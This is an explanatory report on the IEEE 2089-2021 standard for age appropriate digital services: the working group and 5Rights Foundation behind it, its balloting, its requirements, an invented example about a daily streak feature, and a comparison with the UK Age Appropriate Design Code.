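# IEEE 2089-2021, the standard for age appropriate digital services: its working group, the 5Rights Foundation and the UK Age Appropriate Design Code

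## Who wrote the standard: the working group and the 5Rights Foundation

IEEE 2089-2021 is a voluntary technical standard for organisations that run digital services children use. Its full title describes it as a framework for age appropriate digital services based on the "5Rights Principles for Children". It sets out processes that a company, school or public body can use, from the first idea for a product to its shutdown, to work out how a service affects children and change the design to suit them. IEEE, the professional body for engineers that published the standard, defines a child as anyone under 18 and says that one in three people online is a child (IEEE, 2021).

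A working group of 26 volunteers wrote the standard between 2019 and 2021. Katina Michael, a professor at Arizona State University, chaired the group. The vice chair was Beeban Kidron, a member of the UK Parliament and the founder and chair of the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. The foundation also supplied the principles named in the standard's title.

### How a draft becomes an IEEE standard

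The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) develops and publishes IEEE's standards. Its staff run the procedure, and volunteers, whom IEEE does not pay, write the standards. In the notices at the front of IEEE 2089-2021, IEEE states that it does not independently test the information or judgements in the standard. Using an IEEE standard is voluntary, and following one does not in itself satisfy any law.

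A flowchart from IEEE SA (2022) shows how IEEE develops a standard. A committee submits a project authorisation request (PAR), and if the IEEE SA Standards Board approves it, the project has four years to finish. The working group writes a draft, which takes from six months to more than three years. A separate group then votes on the draft, which takes another six months to a year or more. Finally, a review committee examines the file and the Standards Board votes. A published standard stays active for ten years, after which IEEE retires it unless someone has revised it.

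The ballot matters most for the question of independence. IEEE SA's *IEEE-SA Standards Board Operations Manual* (2020) gives the rules as they stood the year before the standard's approval. IEEE SA invites interested people to join the balloting group, and non-members can pay a fee to vote. Each balloter approves, disapproves or abstains. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and the ballot fails if 30% or more of those returned are abstentions. At least 75% of the votes must be yes, not counting abstentions and no votes given without reasons. A subgroup of the working group must answer every comment and send substantive changes and unresolved objections back to the balloters for review. Members of the public outside the balloting group get 60 days to comment.

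After that, the review committee checks only whether the drafters followed the process and leaves technical questions to the balloting group, as IEEE SA's *Gaining the Final Approval* explains. A company that objects to a standard's content cannot appeal to the Standards Board on that ground, because IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* limit appeals to the Board to matters of procedure. The people who draft and ballot an IEEE standard are therefore responsible for its content, and for IEEE 2089 those were two small, overlapping groups.

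According to IEEE's official record (2021), the Standards Board authorised the project on 13 June 2019, under the Emerging Technology Standards Committee of IEEE's Consumer Technology Society. The Board approved the finished text on 9 November 2021, a little under 29 months later and well within the four-year limit. IEEE published it on 30 November.

### 5Rights and a meeting in London

Kidron describes the aim of 5Rights as building "the digital world that young people deserve", through changes in law, technology and culture. The organisation drew up its five principles with young people before the standard existed. They are a child's rights to remove, to know, to safety and support, to informed and conscious use, and to digital literacy. The standard lists them in one definition without expanding on them there, but later requirements apply some of them. For example, the right to remove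 seems to be the basis for a requirement that children be able to retract, correct and delete their data.

5Rights has used satire in its campaigns. In 2021 it ran a website of "Twisted Toys", which were traditional toys with features of the online world added. One was a child's first book of terms and conditions, which supposedly weighed about 30 pounds. Kidron said its word count exactly matched that of TikTok's full set of terms and rules. The standard also began with terms and conditions.

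*How to Design a Digital World Where Children Can Thrive* (IEEE SA, 2022), the transcript of a webinar held on 8 February 2022, records both sides' accounts of how 5Rights came to work with engineers. Konstantinos Karachalios, then managing director of IEEE SA, recalled first meeting Kidron in London, though neither of them gave a date. She told him about a conference where a speaker had taken pride in giving everybody the same access to the internet, and where she alone had thought this might be a problem. He saw her as a political actor with whom the technical community could join forces. Kidron wanted an answer to an objection she kept hearing, that an age appropriate digital world was not technically feasible. She credited Karachalios with encouraging 5Rights to create the standard.

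Karachalios also recalled resistance from people who said that children were their parents' problem, that nobody could write code for this, and that what nobody could code could not become law. He replied that the obstacle was the companies' business model, not the technology. He took this political position as the head of a standards body, which suggests that IEEE SA was more than a neutral host for somebody else's cause.

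### The officers and the members

Michael's research concerns the social and ethical effects of emerging technologies, including their effects on children. She had long been involved in IEEE. A biography in *Is it technically possible to make the digital world age appropriate?*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, lists her as a former editor in chief of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* and a board member of the Australian Privacy Foundation. She told the webinar that the team's diversity was one reason for its success, and that she had never had a better experience in standards work.

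Kidron brought the principles and a connection to lawmaking in the UK. The secretary was Gisele Waters, whom Kidron thanked by name. The technical editor was Ali Hessami, who had also worked on IEEE 7000, IEEE's standard for handling ethical concerns in system design. Kidron called his role pivotal and reckoned that without him the work might have taken another year. (He also supplied the group with snippets of poetry.)

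The other 22 are harder to place. The standard prints their names without employers, and the public accounts describe the group by field:

- IEEE SA's *IEEE Publishes New Standard to Address Age Appropriate Design* (2021), the launch release, lists academia, education, design science, software engineering, law, law enforcement, government agencies and social policy.
- Kidron's list at the webinar was engineering, academia, children's rights, AI, enforcement and business.
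- Nick Martlew, executive director of 5Rights at the time, mentioned telecoms, AI, computer science and legislation in Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *No more excuses* (2022).

Together, these suggest a group weighted towards research, law and public policy, with some industry involvement. None of them names a large platform company as a participant.

Two members had a stated tie to 5Rights: Kidron and Ansgar Koene, whom she introduced at the webinar as a 5Rights trustee. Koene worked on AI ethics and regulation at the consultancy EY and held a research fellowship at the University of Nottingham. He also had his own standing at IEEE, as chair of a separate working group on algorithmic bias. Other members may have had ties to 5Rights too, since the membership list gives only names.

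It is also unclear whether the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, had a seat on the working group. It issued the Age Appropriate Design Code while the group was at work, and the terms "government agencies" and "enforcement" could refer to its staff or to someone else. Karachalios told the webinar that the standard had to be in step with what legislators and regulators had done, and that "we have worked really together all along". This is good evidence of coordination, but it does not establish that the regulator was a member.

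### From terms and conditions to a whole life cycle

The project's scope widened over time. An early project page, 5Rights Foundation's *Standard for an Age Appropriate Digital Services Framework*, announced a suite of standards, the first of which would cover terms and conditions and community guidelines. It would show services how to make sure that children understood what they were agreeing to, and that no child had to agree to terms unsuitable for their age. The scope on the working group's own page, IEEE SA's *IEEE 2089*, is already broader. It still describes the first standard in a family, but it covers developing age appropriate digital services, with terms as one of five key areas.

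The early 5Rights page also lists "5Rights principles", which are not the five entitlements that the standard defines. These principles became chapter headings in the standard, each corresponding to one of clauses 8 to 13. In three of those clauses, the editors changed the title but left an older process name in the body text.

| Principle on the early 5Rights page | Clause title as published | Older name left in the clause |
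|---|---|---|
| Recognising childhood | 8. Recognizing child users and meeting their needs and diversity | |
| Upholding children's rights | 9. Upholding children's rights | |
| Putting the child ahead of commercial interests | 10. Child-centered approach to data use | Commercial Interests and Users Data |
| Offering fair terms for children | 11. Moderation and redress | Offering Fair Terms to Children |
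| Presenting information in an age appropriate way | 12. Presenting published terms in age appropriate formats | |
| Putting the child ahead of platform status | 13. Implementing the framework, including across the supply chain | Intermediary Platform Status Considerations |

Other traces of the first plan remain in clauses 9 and 11. The stated purpose of clause 9 is to verify that a service's published terms embody children's rights, which is oddly narrow for a clause with that title. The opening of clause 11 describes everything before it as a set of processes for creating fair terms.

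Around this core the group added clause 7 on preparation, clause 14 on risk-based design, and clause 15 on deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. These turned a document about what a service tells children into one about how engineers build and run it. The two parts meet in clause 14, which the standard describes as a "handover" from the people who speak for children to the technical leads. The order in which the group wrote the clauses is inferred from leftover material, though that material is consistent. On 21 March 2024 IEEE SA took up the subject of terms again by authorising a separate project on terms and conditions for children's online engagement.

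### What the method owes to IEEE 7000

The 5Rights principles and the early project page don't account for some of the terms in the engineering clauses. The standard defines a "value lead" as a person who coordinates drawing out values, ranking them and tracing them into the design. Notes in clauses 7 to 13 recommend this person's guidance. Yet the value lead is not among the seven project roles in clause 6, which include an "Age Appropriate Lead" with a very similar job. Annex A, on the file of evidence an organisation should build, repeatedly refers to "ethically aligned" design. It looks as though somebody adapted a general method for building ethical values into systems and replaced most, but not all, of the old terms.

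IEEE 2089 probably draws on IEEE 7000, given the subject of IEEE 7000 and Hessami's work on both standards. In the launch release, Karachalios placed the new standard "alongside the IEEE 7000 series" in a generation of standards concerned with ethics by design. But IEEE 2089 does not acknowledge IEEE 7000 as a source, and lists it in neither its normative references nor its bibliography. Settling how much the drafters carried over would require a clause-by-clause comparison of the two texts.

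### How independent was the group?

Eleven people voted in the ballot, and six of them had been in the working group: Michael, Kidron, Waters, Hessami, Koene and Yu Yuan. All four officers voted on their own draft. The published list notes that balloters may have approved, disapproved or abstained, but it doesn't show how each person voted.

IEEE's rules allow this. IEEE SA requires that no single interest category hold more than a third of a balloting group, and recommends at least ten members. Categories include producer, user, general interest and academic, but there is no category for people who helped write the draft. If the eleven voters were the whole group, no category can have had more than three seats. Balloters classify themselves, though, and someone in Koene's position could reasonably have picked more than one label. The current edition of IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations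 Manual* keeps both the cap and self-classification. The cap is a decent guard against one industry packing a vote, but it is much less useful for detecting a commitment shared by people from different professions.

The six voters from the working group made up 55% of the eleven, short of the 75% approval a draft needs. If all eleven votes counted, nine had to approve, so at least three approvals came from outside the working group, which is somewhat reassuring. But the 30% rule allowed up to three abstentions, and with three, six approvals out of eight would have been enough, so the working group's voters could have passed the draft alone.

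IEEE SA also has a rule against dominance, which its current bylaws define as using superior leverage, strength or representation to shut out fair consideration of other views. The usual remedy is to count the votes of everyone affiliated with the dominating party as one. This would have reduced the two votes from people with known 5Rights ties to one. A committee that suspects dominance reports it to the secretary of the Standards Board. When the Board approved IEEE 2089, its secretary was Karachalios, who had encouraged 5Rights to start the project. The Board as a whole decides on such reports, though, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone made one.

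There is also a strong case for including 5Rights in the working group. IEEE wants a balloting group to reach consensus among all the interests a standard significantly affects, and the people most affected by this one are children, who are unlikely to join an engineering committee. According to the standard, a technology's owners usually have the most influence over its design, while users can often only accept the product as it is or go without it, and this imbalance is worst when the user is a child. A working group made up only of engineers and companies would have reproduced that imbalance. 5Rights had also gathered the views of children in 28 countries for the United Nations guidance on children's rights online, which the standard tells organisations to apply.

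Nobody hid the arrangement. Martlew wrote that 5Rights and IEEE SA had developed the standard "in collaboration", and the standard's title names 5Rights as the source of its principles. It seems fair to call IEEE 2089 a joint product of an advocacy body and a standards body, approved through an open procedure. It would be wrong to cite it as the engineering profession's independent endorsement of the 5Rights position, because 5Rights helped write it and took part in the vote.

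Companies that run large services for children would have to bear the cost of the standard, but the public accounts do not show that any of them helped draft it or voted on it, which may be the more serious gap. The five balloters from outside the working group were Werner Hoelzl, Piotr Karocki, Ting Li, Rajesh Murthy and Pablo Rivas Perea, and the standard does not list their employers. IEEE SA does have that information, and once a standard is approved, anyone can ask the chair of the responsible committee for the balloting list, which includes each voter's affiliation and interest category.

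## What the standard requires of a digital service

IEEE 2089 prescribes a process that an organisation must follow and document. It contains few specifications that an engineer could check with a measuring instrument. In Chelvachandran and Michael's conversation in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022), Katina Michael contrasted this with standards that describe hardware or protocols. Konstantinos Karachalios told the IEEE SA webinar that he wanted the standard to become "the Wi-Fi for ethics", though he conceded that nothing technical forces anyone to adopt it. An app that ignores IEEE 2089 still works, whereas a device that ignores the Wi-Fi standard can't connect to a Wi-Fi network.

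The process fits around a company's normal way of developing software. A team can carry out the tasks in any order that suits the project and repeat them as the design changes, but it can't skip any. Some quite specific rules about design and data are scattered among the process steps, and these are the strictest part of the text.

### Which services it covers

The standard covers services that engage with children or that children are likely to use, regardless of the intended audience. This includes general messaging apps and shopping sites as well as games and homework tools. IEEE does not define "likely", but suggests that organisations find out from their own analytics, from surveys, or from research on similar services.

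The definition of a user is broad too, and includes people whose personal data a system holds, even if they don't know about it. A data broker that has never dealt with a child directly can therefore be in scope. The standard applies to new products, major revisions, tailored systems that an organisation buys, and systems that universities build for research.

### "Shall", "should" and the conformance rule

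IEEE uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Clauses 7 to 15 each describe one process, with its purpose, outcomes, tasks, inputs and outputs. Most tasks are worded as instructions, such as "Encourage time off", but all are mandatory because a single "shall" introduces each task list. Inputs and outputs are required only if a task calls for them, and notes are informational.

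To claim full conformance, an organisation must demonstrate every outcome and every required task in those nine clauses. The standard has no lower level of conformance for a service that meets only most of them.

### The seven roles

Clause 6 lists seven roles that somebody on the project has to fill:

- **Top Management Champion**: commits the organisation to age appropriate design and settles conflicts over strategy.
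- **System Expert**: turns the aims into technical requirements.
- **Age Appropriate Lead**: runs the risk work and keeps the register.
- **Child Rights Advocate**: speaks for children who can't be in the meeting.
- **Senior Product Manager**: puts the decisions into effect across engineering, marketing and support.
- **Moderator**: chairs discussions with stakeholders, including children. (This person has nothing to do with removing posts.)
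- **Transparency Manager**: records decisions and who is accountable for them.

One person can hold several roles, and in a very small firm the owner can be the Champion.

### Preparation, age and rights: clauses 7 to 9

Under Clause 7, which comes first, the team explores how the service affects children, including unintended effects, effects of misuse, and effects of algorithms that change as they learn. It must form a representative panel of stakeholders or use independent advocates with enough expertise to represent them. It also needs a way to consult a diverse range of children, directly or through a third party, and a separate way to consult parents. Before recording its findings, the team takes them back to the panel or advocates, including children and parents.

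Consulting children is probably the most expensive part of the process. Chelvachandran and Michael discuss the likely complaints: a child taking part needs an accompanying adult, designers may need official clearance to work with children, and parents have to consent to any observation or recording. Michael answers that a company which consults late may have to halt development over a harm it had not foreseen.

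Under clause 8, an organisation can either identify which users are children, using age assurance in proportion to the risk, or make the whole service suitable for everyone. In either case, it must reduce harmful content, contact and conduct, as well as "contract" risks, which arise from the terms of the child's agreement with the company. It must also protect children from features that extend use, "particularly at night". Other tasks cover moderation in local languages, accessibility, and the needs of children without an active parent.

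Under Clause 9, the team assesses the service against the United Nations guidance on children's rights online, General Comment 25. Where rights conflict, the best interests of the child are paramount. For example, a filter that blocks sexual content might also block health information that a teenager has a right to find. The standard gives no method for applying the principle in such cases.

### Data and persuasive design: clause 10

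Clause 10 contains most of the firm prohibitions. An organisation must not profile children for targeted advertising. It must collect only the data it needs for the parts of the service that a child is knowingly using, and must not sell or share that data without a compelling reason that puts the child's interests above commercial ones. If a service is free at the basic level, the organisation must not take a child's data in exchange for access. The clause also gives children the right to delete their data, which parents can exercise where relevant.

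The same clause says to turn off "persuasive features that push engagement by default". The wording is ambiguous, but it probably means that these features should be off by default. A separate task requires the organisation to turn off features it has identified as risky or dangerous and make them unavailable to children. Because those features have their own rule, a child can presumably switch on a feature that is only persuasive.

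If applied seriously, this rule would change many products. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, posed as teenagers in the EU on 17 of the largest platforms and recorded 583 instances of designs that prolong use, about 34 per platform. Social media services had twice as many as the others. IEEE 2089 doesn't define "persuasive features", so some of these instances might not count, but a large social network could hardly conform without redesigning much of its interface for children.

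### Redress and published terms: clauses 11 and 12

Clause 11 requires both trained human moderators and automated systems, with investment in proportion to the service's size and risks. Children and parents must have prominent, easy tools for complaining and a way to appeal decisions. They must be able to take unresolved appeals to an expert third party or a regulator. The company must tell children what action it took. Response times must be "reasonable", but the clause doesn't set a specific limit. A company that finds one of its terms unfair must stop enforcing it and add it to a list of terms never to use again.

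Clause 12 covers published terms, meaning any document that sets the rules between a child and an organisation. The organisation must test drafts with a diverse group of children, offer more than one format (the suggestions include cartoons, audio and video), and check that simpler wording hasn't changed or hidden the meaning. It can't use tick-box consent when the user is a child, or ask a child to accept everything at registration if that won't produce informed consent. It must let a child agree to one part of a service without accepting the rest, and must ask again when the terms change.

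Under a stronger rule later in the standard, an organisation must not ask children to agree to terms they can't understand or validly consent to. This rules out nearly any contract with a four-year-old. At the IEEE SA webinar, Michael gave the example of a game that asks a child of three, four or five whether its camera may put their face into the game. Where a child can't consent, the organisation takes a "risk-based approach" to asking a parent. The standard also recommends, but does not require, that parental consent not be used to lessen a child's protections.

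### From suppliers to shutdown: clauses 13 to 15

Clause 13 requires suppliers and contractors to uphold the standard too, and requires staff training. It also refers to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The organisation must verify that this protection does not prevent it from offering an age appropriate service, which seems to mean that it cannot use legal immunity to justify leaving a service unchanged.

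The technical leads take over in clause 14. They decide how much risk is tolerable in each setting, assess each hazard against that limit, rank the results and choose what to fix. They also assess benefits, since the standard treats opportunities for children as something to build up. They must then check that children and other stakeholders find the measures acceptable, test the design with them and improve it based on the results. The finished version becomes a baseline under formal change control, so that later changes can be traced.

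Clause 15 covers the service once it is live. At regular intervals chosen by the organisation, the team collects field data and feedback and checks that its fixes still work. When a service closes, the team must verify that the shutdown doesn't undermine children's rights, data or privacy.

### The register and the conformity case

The standard requires an organisation to keep an Age Appropriate Register, a running log of hazards, opportunities, requirements and decisions. Nearly every clause ends with a task to update it, and Michael called it a highlight of the standard. Annex B of the IEEE text gives an illustrative layout with 19 fields, including a reference number, a date and the name of the person responsible for the risk, but an organisation can use another layout.

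The Case for Age Appropriate Conformity is the argument built on that evidence. Annex A compares it to a safety case, the structured file engineers in hazardous industries use to argue that a system is safe enough to run. It covers the service and its boundaries, the people consulted, the risks and their treatment, and a final claim that the product is age appropriate. The annex is labelled normative, which would normally mean binding, but in its text the record is "highly desirable" and the list of contents is "recommended". Clause 14 partly resolves this by making a draft of the case a required task, though the organisation largely decides what goes into it.

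The model policy statement for the enterprise in Annex D is less polished than the other supporting documents. Its promise of "fun activities" and its signature line for the management committee make it read like a youth club's policy.

### A worked example: the daily streak

In an invented example, a messaging app with many 13-year-old users counts the days in a row on which two friends have exchanged messages. If either friend hasn't written by 11 pm, the app sends an alert that the streak will end at midnight. Chen and colleagues identified four strategies and would probably class this one as pressure, in which a design creates a social or other obligation to open the app.

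During preparation, 13-year-olds on the consultation panel tell the team that they stay awake to protect their streaks. The team opens an entry in the register, using some of the fields from Annex B:

| Register field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Aspect | Daily streak with an 11 pm alert |
| Context | Phones in bedrooms on school nights, users aged 13 |
| Hazard or opportunity | Hazard: lost sleep, and fear of letting a friend down |
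| Scale of impact | 40% of 13-year-olds with a streak open the app after 11 pm at least twice a week |
| Potential mitigation options | Remove streaks; stop late alerts; let a streak pause |
| Risk tolerability criteria | No feature may prompt a child to open the app between 9 pm and 7 am |
| Age appropriate duty holder | The Age Appropriate Lead |

A second entry records an opportunity, because some children say that streaks help them keep up with friends who have moved away.

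The team then ranks the risk. The alert plainly breaks the team's own criterion and affects many children, so the team marks it for "Treatment" rather than "Accept/Own", the label for risks that an organisation decides to tolerate and monitor. Kidron said in the IEEE SA webinar that a company can delete a risky feature, redesign it, or manage the risk. This team chooses a redesign. Streaks are now off by default, alerts stop at 9 pm, and a missed day pauses the count instead of resetting it. The team must also decide whether to identify its child users or make the change for everyone, and it chooses the latter.

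In testing, the team first verifies that each fix works as intended, for example that alerts stop at 9 pm on a phone that has changed time zone. It then validates the whole design with children. The 13-year-olds point out that an hourglass still appears beside a friend's name late in the evening and worries them as much as the alert did. The team removes the hourglass and records the change. Clause 14 requires published terms to state the risks that remain, so the team also adds a plain sentence to the terms saying that streaks can make people feel they have to reply.

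Three months after launch, the monitoring data show less late-night use, but some children now send each other reminders at 11.30 pm. The midnight deadline had been part of the problem from the start, so the team opens a new entry, consults the panel again and moves the deadline to 6 pm. If the team ever removes streaks, it will have to handle the stored streak histories in a way that protects the children's privacy.

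The streak and the alert do more damage together than either would alone. CEN and CENELEC's *Age appropriate digital services framework* (2023), the European adaptation, includes an instruction for teams to look for such combinations, which the IEEE original lacks.

### How much it demands in practice

The conformance rule is strict as written, and some of the required outcomes are absolute. An organisation has to show that it has identified "all hazards" and that its product realises children's rights, and it's hard to see how anyone could prove either. But many tasks begin with the word "consider". For example, a team must consider whether its service is affordable, and a note of a brief discussion would arguably be enough. How demanding the standard is therefore depends on who interprets it, and IEEE says it does not respond to requests for interpretation. IEEE's status page lists no active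 project to revise the text.

The safeguards against self-serving judgements are weak. The standard does not require any role to be independent, so a product manager whose bonus depends on daily use could also serve as the Child Rights Advocate. Advice from an expert in child development "may improve outcomes", but an organisation can conform without it and without outside assessors. The first task in clause 7 includes verifying that the role holders act in good faith. Kidron said at the webinar that good practice "looks like honest answers", which reasonably describes a company that already wants to do well. For any other company, the main check is the duty to consult children and parents, and the company runs that consultation itself.

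I think most readers would agree that the treatment of risk is the biggest gap, because the ranking decides which hazards get fixed. The standard's scope includes "a specific impact rating system and evaluation criteria", as does the project scope in IEEE's *Standard for Age Appropriate Digital Services Framework*. But the text contains only an illustrative matrix, introduced in a note, and an instruction that organisations set their own criteria. Another note allows them to rank a risk by the financial damage it might cause if they leave it alone. A second company could decide that an hour's lost sleep is tolerable and file the same streak under "Accept/Own". The fixed duties would still require streaks to be off by default, but the company could argue that a gentler 11 pm alert was enough protection for children who had switched them on. CEN and CENELEC kept both that scope wording and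 the matrix in their version.

Outsiders would have trouble spotting this, because an organisation need only consider publishing its findings and its register. They would see the remaining risks it discloses in its published terms, but not the scores or the reasoning behind them.

The drafters reply that the standard has to suit organisations of all types and sizes. A two-person studio can't appoint seven separate people or keep a child psychologist on staff, and a rating scale that works for a spelling game might be useless for a social network. IEEE describes the processes as "a floor of compliance and not a ceiling of ambition", and expects smaller firms to buy certified systems or ones from trusted sources. This is a fair defence of flexibility, but it doesn't explain why a company with thousands of engineers needs no independent reviewer. The standard already scales spending on moderation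 to a service's size and risks, and the drafters could have scaled requirements for independent review in the same way.

Describing the standard as a "floor" is also hard to reconcile with how 5Rights presented it. Nick Martlew wrote for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center that it is "not the bare minimum" and "sets the bar high". He is right about the bans on advertising profiles and tick-box consent, which would require many services to make real changes. The rules on who checks the work and what scale they use are much closer to a bare minimum.

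## How the standard relates to the UK Age Appropriate Design Code

When IEEE published its standard, "age appropriate" was already a term in UK law. Since September 2021 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has had to take the Age Appropriate Design Code, often called the Children's Code, into account when it judges how online services use children's data. Kidron campaigned for the law that led to the Code before she became vice chair of the IEEE working group. The two texts share several aims and some nearly identical wording, but the Code covers only personal data and, unlike the standard, is backed by a regulator.

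### Kidron's amendment

The Code began as an amendment to a data protection bill. Kidron led the debate in Parliament, according to the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2020) credits the Code's existence largely to campaigners who insisted on changing the bill, and names 5Rights as one of the most prominent. The amendment became section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which requires the Information Commissioner to prepare a code on the design of online services that children are likely to access. The Commissioner must first consult children, parents, child development experts and people who represent children's interests.

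Parliament left most of the Code's content to the regulator. The Act defines the standards as those the Commissioner considers desirable, having regard to the best interests of children. Parliament set the scope itself, choosing "likely to be accessed by" over narrower wording. ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), the current edition of the Code, explains that Parliament did so because child protection rules elsewhere had covered only services designed for children, and so missed many that children used.

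In April 2019 the ICO opened a consultation on a draft of the Code containing 16 standards (ICO, 2019). The final version, with 15, went before Parliament on 11 June 2020 and came into force on 2 September 2020, after which companies had 12 months to adapt. IEEE authorised work on IEEE 2089 two months after the draft Code appeared and approved the finished text two months after the adaptation period ended. The working group could therefore consult a version of the Code throughout its work.

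### What the Code covers

The Code's 15 standards are best interests of the child, data protection impact assessments, age appropriate application, transparency, detrimental use of data, policies and community standards, default settings, data minimisation, data sharing, geolocation, parental controls, profiling, nudge techniques, connected toys and devices, and online tools. A service must implement every standard that is relevant to it.

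The Code applies to most commercial online services that process personal data and that under-18s in the UK are likely to use, including apps, games, search engines, social media, shops and connected toys. "Likely" means more probable than not. The Code also applies to many companies based abroad if they offer services to people in the UK. The exceptions include counselling services, scheduled broadcasts, websites that only advertise a physical business, and types of public services that are not normally sold.

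IEEE 2089 has none of these exceptions, so a counselling app for teenagers could follow the standard even though it is outside the Code. The Code has been harder to apply to software that schools buy. In *A step towards clarity*, Atabey, Hooper and colleagues welcomed ICO guidance under which a provider's legal role depends on how much control it has over children's data, whatever it calls itself.

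### Its legal force, and what changed in 2026

Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, wrote in her foreword that the Code is "not a new law". Under section 127 of the Act, the ICO must take the Code into account when it decides whether a service has complied with data protection law, and courts must do so where the Code is relevant. A company that departs from the Code does not automatically break the law, but it will find it harder to show that it uses children's data fairly, as the law requires. The maximum fine for unfair use is £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

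Parliament has since put part of the Code's approach into statute. Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, amends the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Anyone designing a service that children are likely to use must now take account of "children's higher protection matters". These are how best to protect and support children using the service, the fact that children may be less aware of the risks of sharing data, and their different needs at different ages. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, concludes that the change strengthens the Code without making it binding legislation.

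The Code's 15 standards have not changed. According to ICO's *Using children's information*, updated on 15 May 2026, a service that already conforms to the Code is likely to meet the new duty. The legal news site Mondaq notes that the ICO made its updates without consultation, presumably because they clarify existing requirements and add no major new ones. The ICO's introductory page, *The Children's Code*, carries a notice that it is under review because of the 2025 Act and may change. The government has also committed to separate codes on education technology and on AI and automated decisions. 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law* attributes this commitment partly to advocacy by Kidron and 5Rights.

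### How the standard draws on the Code

IEEE 2089-2021 defines "age appropriate" as suitable for a person of a particular age, with a note that the concept is "most associated" with the UK Code in the digital context. The Code is also the first example in Annex E, a list of relevant laws, and appears in the bibliography, but none of these references is binding.

A task in clause 10 may matter more. It requires an organisation to meet the data protection regime for children wherever its service operates, with examples in Annex E. A company with child users in the UK could therefore hardly claim full conformance to IEEE 2089 while ignoring the Code.

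Some of the standard's wording is almost the same as the Code's. Both limit data collection to the parts of a service "in which a child is actively and knowingly engaged", and both forbid sharing a child's data without "a compelling reason to do so". The Code came first, so the drafters of the standard almost certainly took these phrases from it. This doesn't show that anyone from the ICO helped write the standard, since the Code was public.

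At the IEEE SA webinar, Karachalios described a sequence in which Kidron acted first "as a lawmaker", the ICO followed with the Code, and companies then needed "more concrete guidelines" on how to do a good job. The ICO had left room for such a document by stating that the Code's standards "are not intended as technical standards" and that different services will need different technical solutions.

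### The two texts compared

| Subject | UK Code | IEEE 2089 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Assess risks from data use before launch; consult the ICO about any high risk left unmitigated | Assess all effects on children, good and bad; keep a register |
| Age appropriate application | Establish age with certainty that suits the data risks, or protect all users | Use age assurance in proportion to risk, or make the service suitable for everyone |
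| Transparency | Clear, prominent information suited to the child's age, with short explanations when data use begins | Terms in several formats, tested with children; no tick-box consent |
| Default settings | High privacy, unless there is a compelling reason otherwise | Features that lessen privacy off; persuasive features off too |
| Data sharing | Only for a compelling reason, taking account of the child's best interests | Only for a compelling reason, with the child's interests above commercial ones |
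| Profiling | Off by default, with some exceptions; safeguards if on | No profiling for targeted advertising |
| Nudging | No nudges towards giving up data or privacy | No inappropriate commercial nudging; no harmful nudges in published terms |

The difference is clearest in advertising, where the standard is stricter than UK law. Under the Code, a social network may show a 15-year-old adverts based on their browsing if the feature is off by default, the teenager gives valid consent and suitable safeguards are in place. For a child under 13, a parent must consent. Under IEEE 2089, the network could not profile the teenager for advertising at all.

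IEEE 2089 also gives more weight to the child's interests than the Code does. It treats them as "paramount" when rights conflict, which is stronger than the UN Convention's phrase, "a primary consideration". The Code uses the Convention's phrase and lets a company weigh the child's interests against other interests, although the ICO thinks commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's privacy.

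The Code is stronger than the standard on impact assessments. A company that finds a high risk and can't reduce it must consult the ICO before going ahead, and the ICO can ask to see the assessment. IEEE 2089 has no such outside check. The Code also lists harms that every assessment must consider, including compulsive use, peer pressure and poor sleep, whereas the standard leaves each team to draw up its own list.

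The daily streak with an 11 pm alert, the invented example used earlier, would probably conflict with both texts. The Code would apply less directly, through the streak's use of personal data, since a streak depends on a record of what each child has done. The ICO treats features that use personal data to exploit peer pressure as likely to breach the fairness principle, and it lists "timed notifications that respond to inactivity" among potentially harmful strategies. A video player that starts the next clip for everyone, without using personal data, could keep a child up just as late. IEEE 2089 would cover that player, but the Code's rules on extended use would not.

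### What each one adds

The standard's rules on moderation go well beyond data protection. The Code requires a service to enforce the rules it publishes, and light-touch enforcement is unlikely to be enough where the risks are high. But the ICO does not regulate content, and the Code has no general requirement for human moderators, whereas IEEE 2089 does. The standard also lets children take an appeal outside the company, while the Code's online tools serve mainly to let children use their data rights and report concerns. The standard is less specific about deadlines. It calls for "reasonable" response times, while UK data protection law normally gives a company one month to answer a data request.

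IEEE 2089 requires every organisation that claims conformance to consult children. The ICO expects larger organisations to do so in most cases, but lets a company skip consultation if it records why and can defend the decision. The standard also covers the closure of a service and suppliers in general, whereas the Code's duties on third parties mostly concern what happens to the data.

The Code is more specific on three subjects that have no clause of their own in IEEE 2089:

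- **Geolocation.** Location options must be off by default unless there is a compelling reason, and a child must see an obvious sign when tracking is active. An option that shows a child's location to other people must switch itself off after each session.
- **Parental controls.** A child must be able to see when a parent is monitoring them, for example through a lit icon. The nearest rule in IEEE 2089 is that children should get an explanation of any data shared with their parents.
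- **Connected toys.** The ICO advises makers to show on the packaging that a toy processes personal data, and to signal when it is recording or listening. A toy waiting for its name should not collect personal data.

The standard's general rules would cover some of this, since live location sharing lessens privacy, but an engineer would learn more from the Code about what to build. Unlike IEEE 2089, the Code also divides childhood into five age bands, from 0–5 to 16–17, and suggests different prompts and explanations for each.

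### Legal standing and certification

IEEE warns that following its standard does not establish compliance with any law, so a company can't answer an ICO investigation simply by showing that it conforms. The Age Appropriate Register might still help, because it would supply much of the evidence on risks, consultation and design changes for an impact assessment under the Code. The company would still have to add the legal parts, such as the lawful basis for using the data and the reasons why that use is necessary.

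A contract can make the standard binding, and IEEE lists agreements between buyers and suppliers among the standard's uses. For instance, an education authority could require an app maker to conform, then enforce that requirement like any other contract term.

The ICO does not appear to have formally recognised IEEE 2089. Neither the Code's 15 standards nor the ICO's history of the Code mentions it. This is partly because the ICO issued the Code 15 months before IEEE published the standard. The Code does refer to another technical document, PAS 1296, on online age checking. Companies could still refer to IEEE 2089 in their impact assessments, since the ICO tells them to include relevant industry standards.

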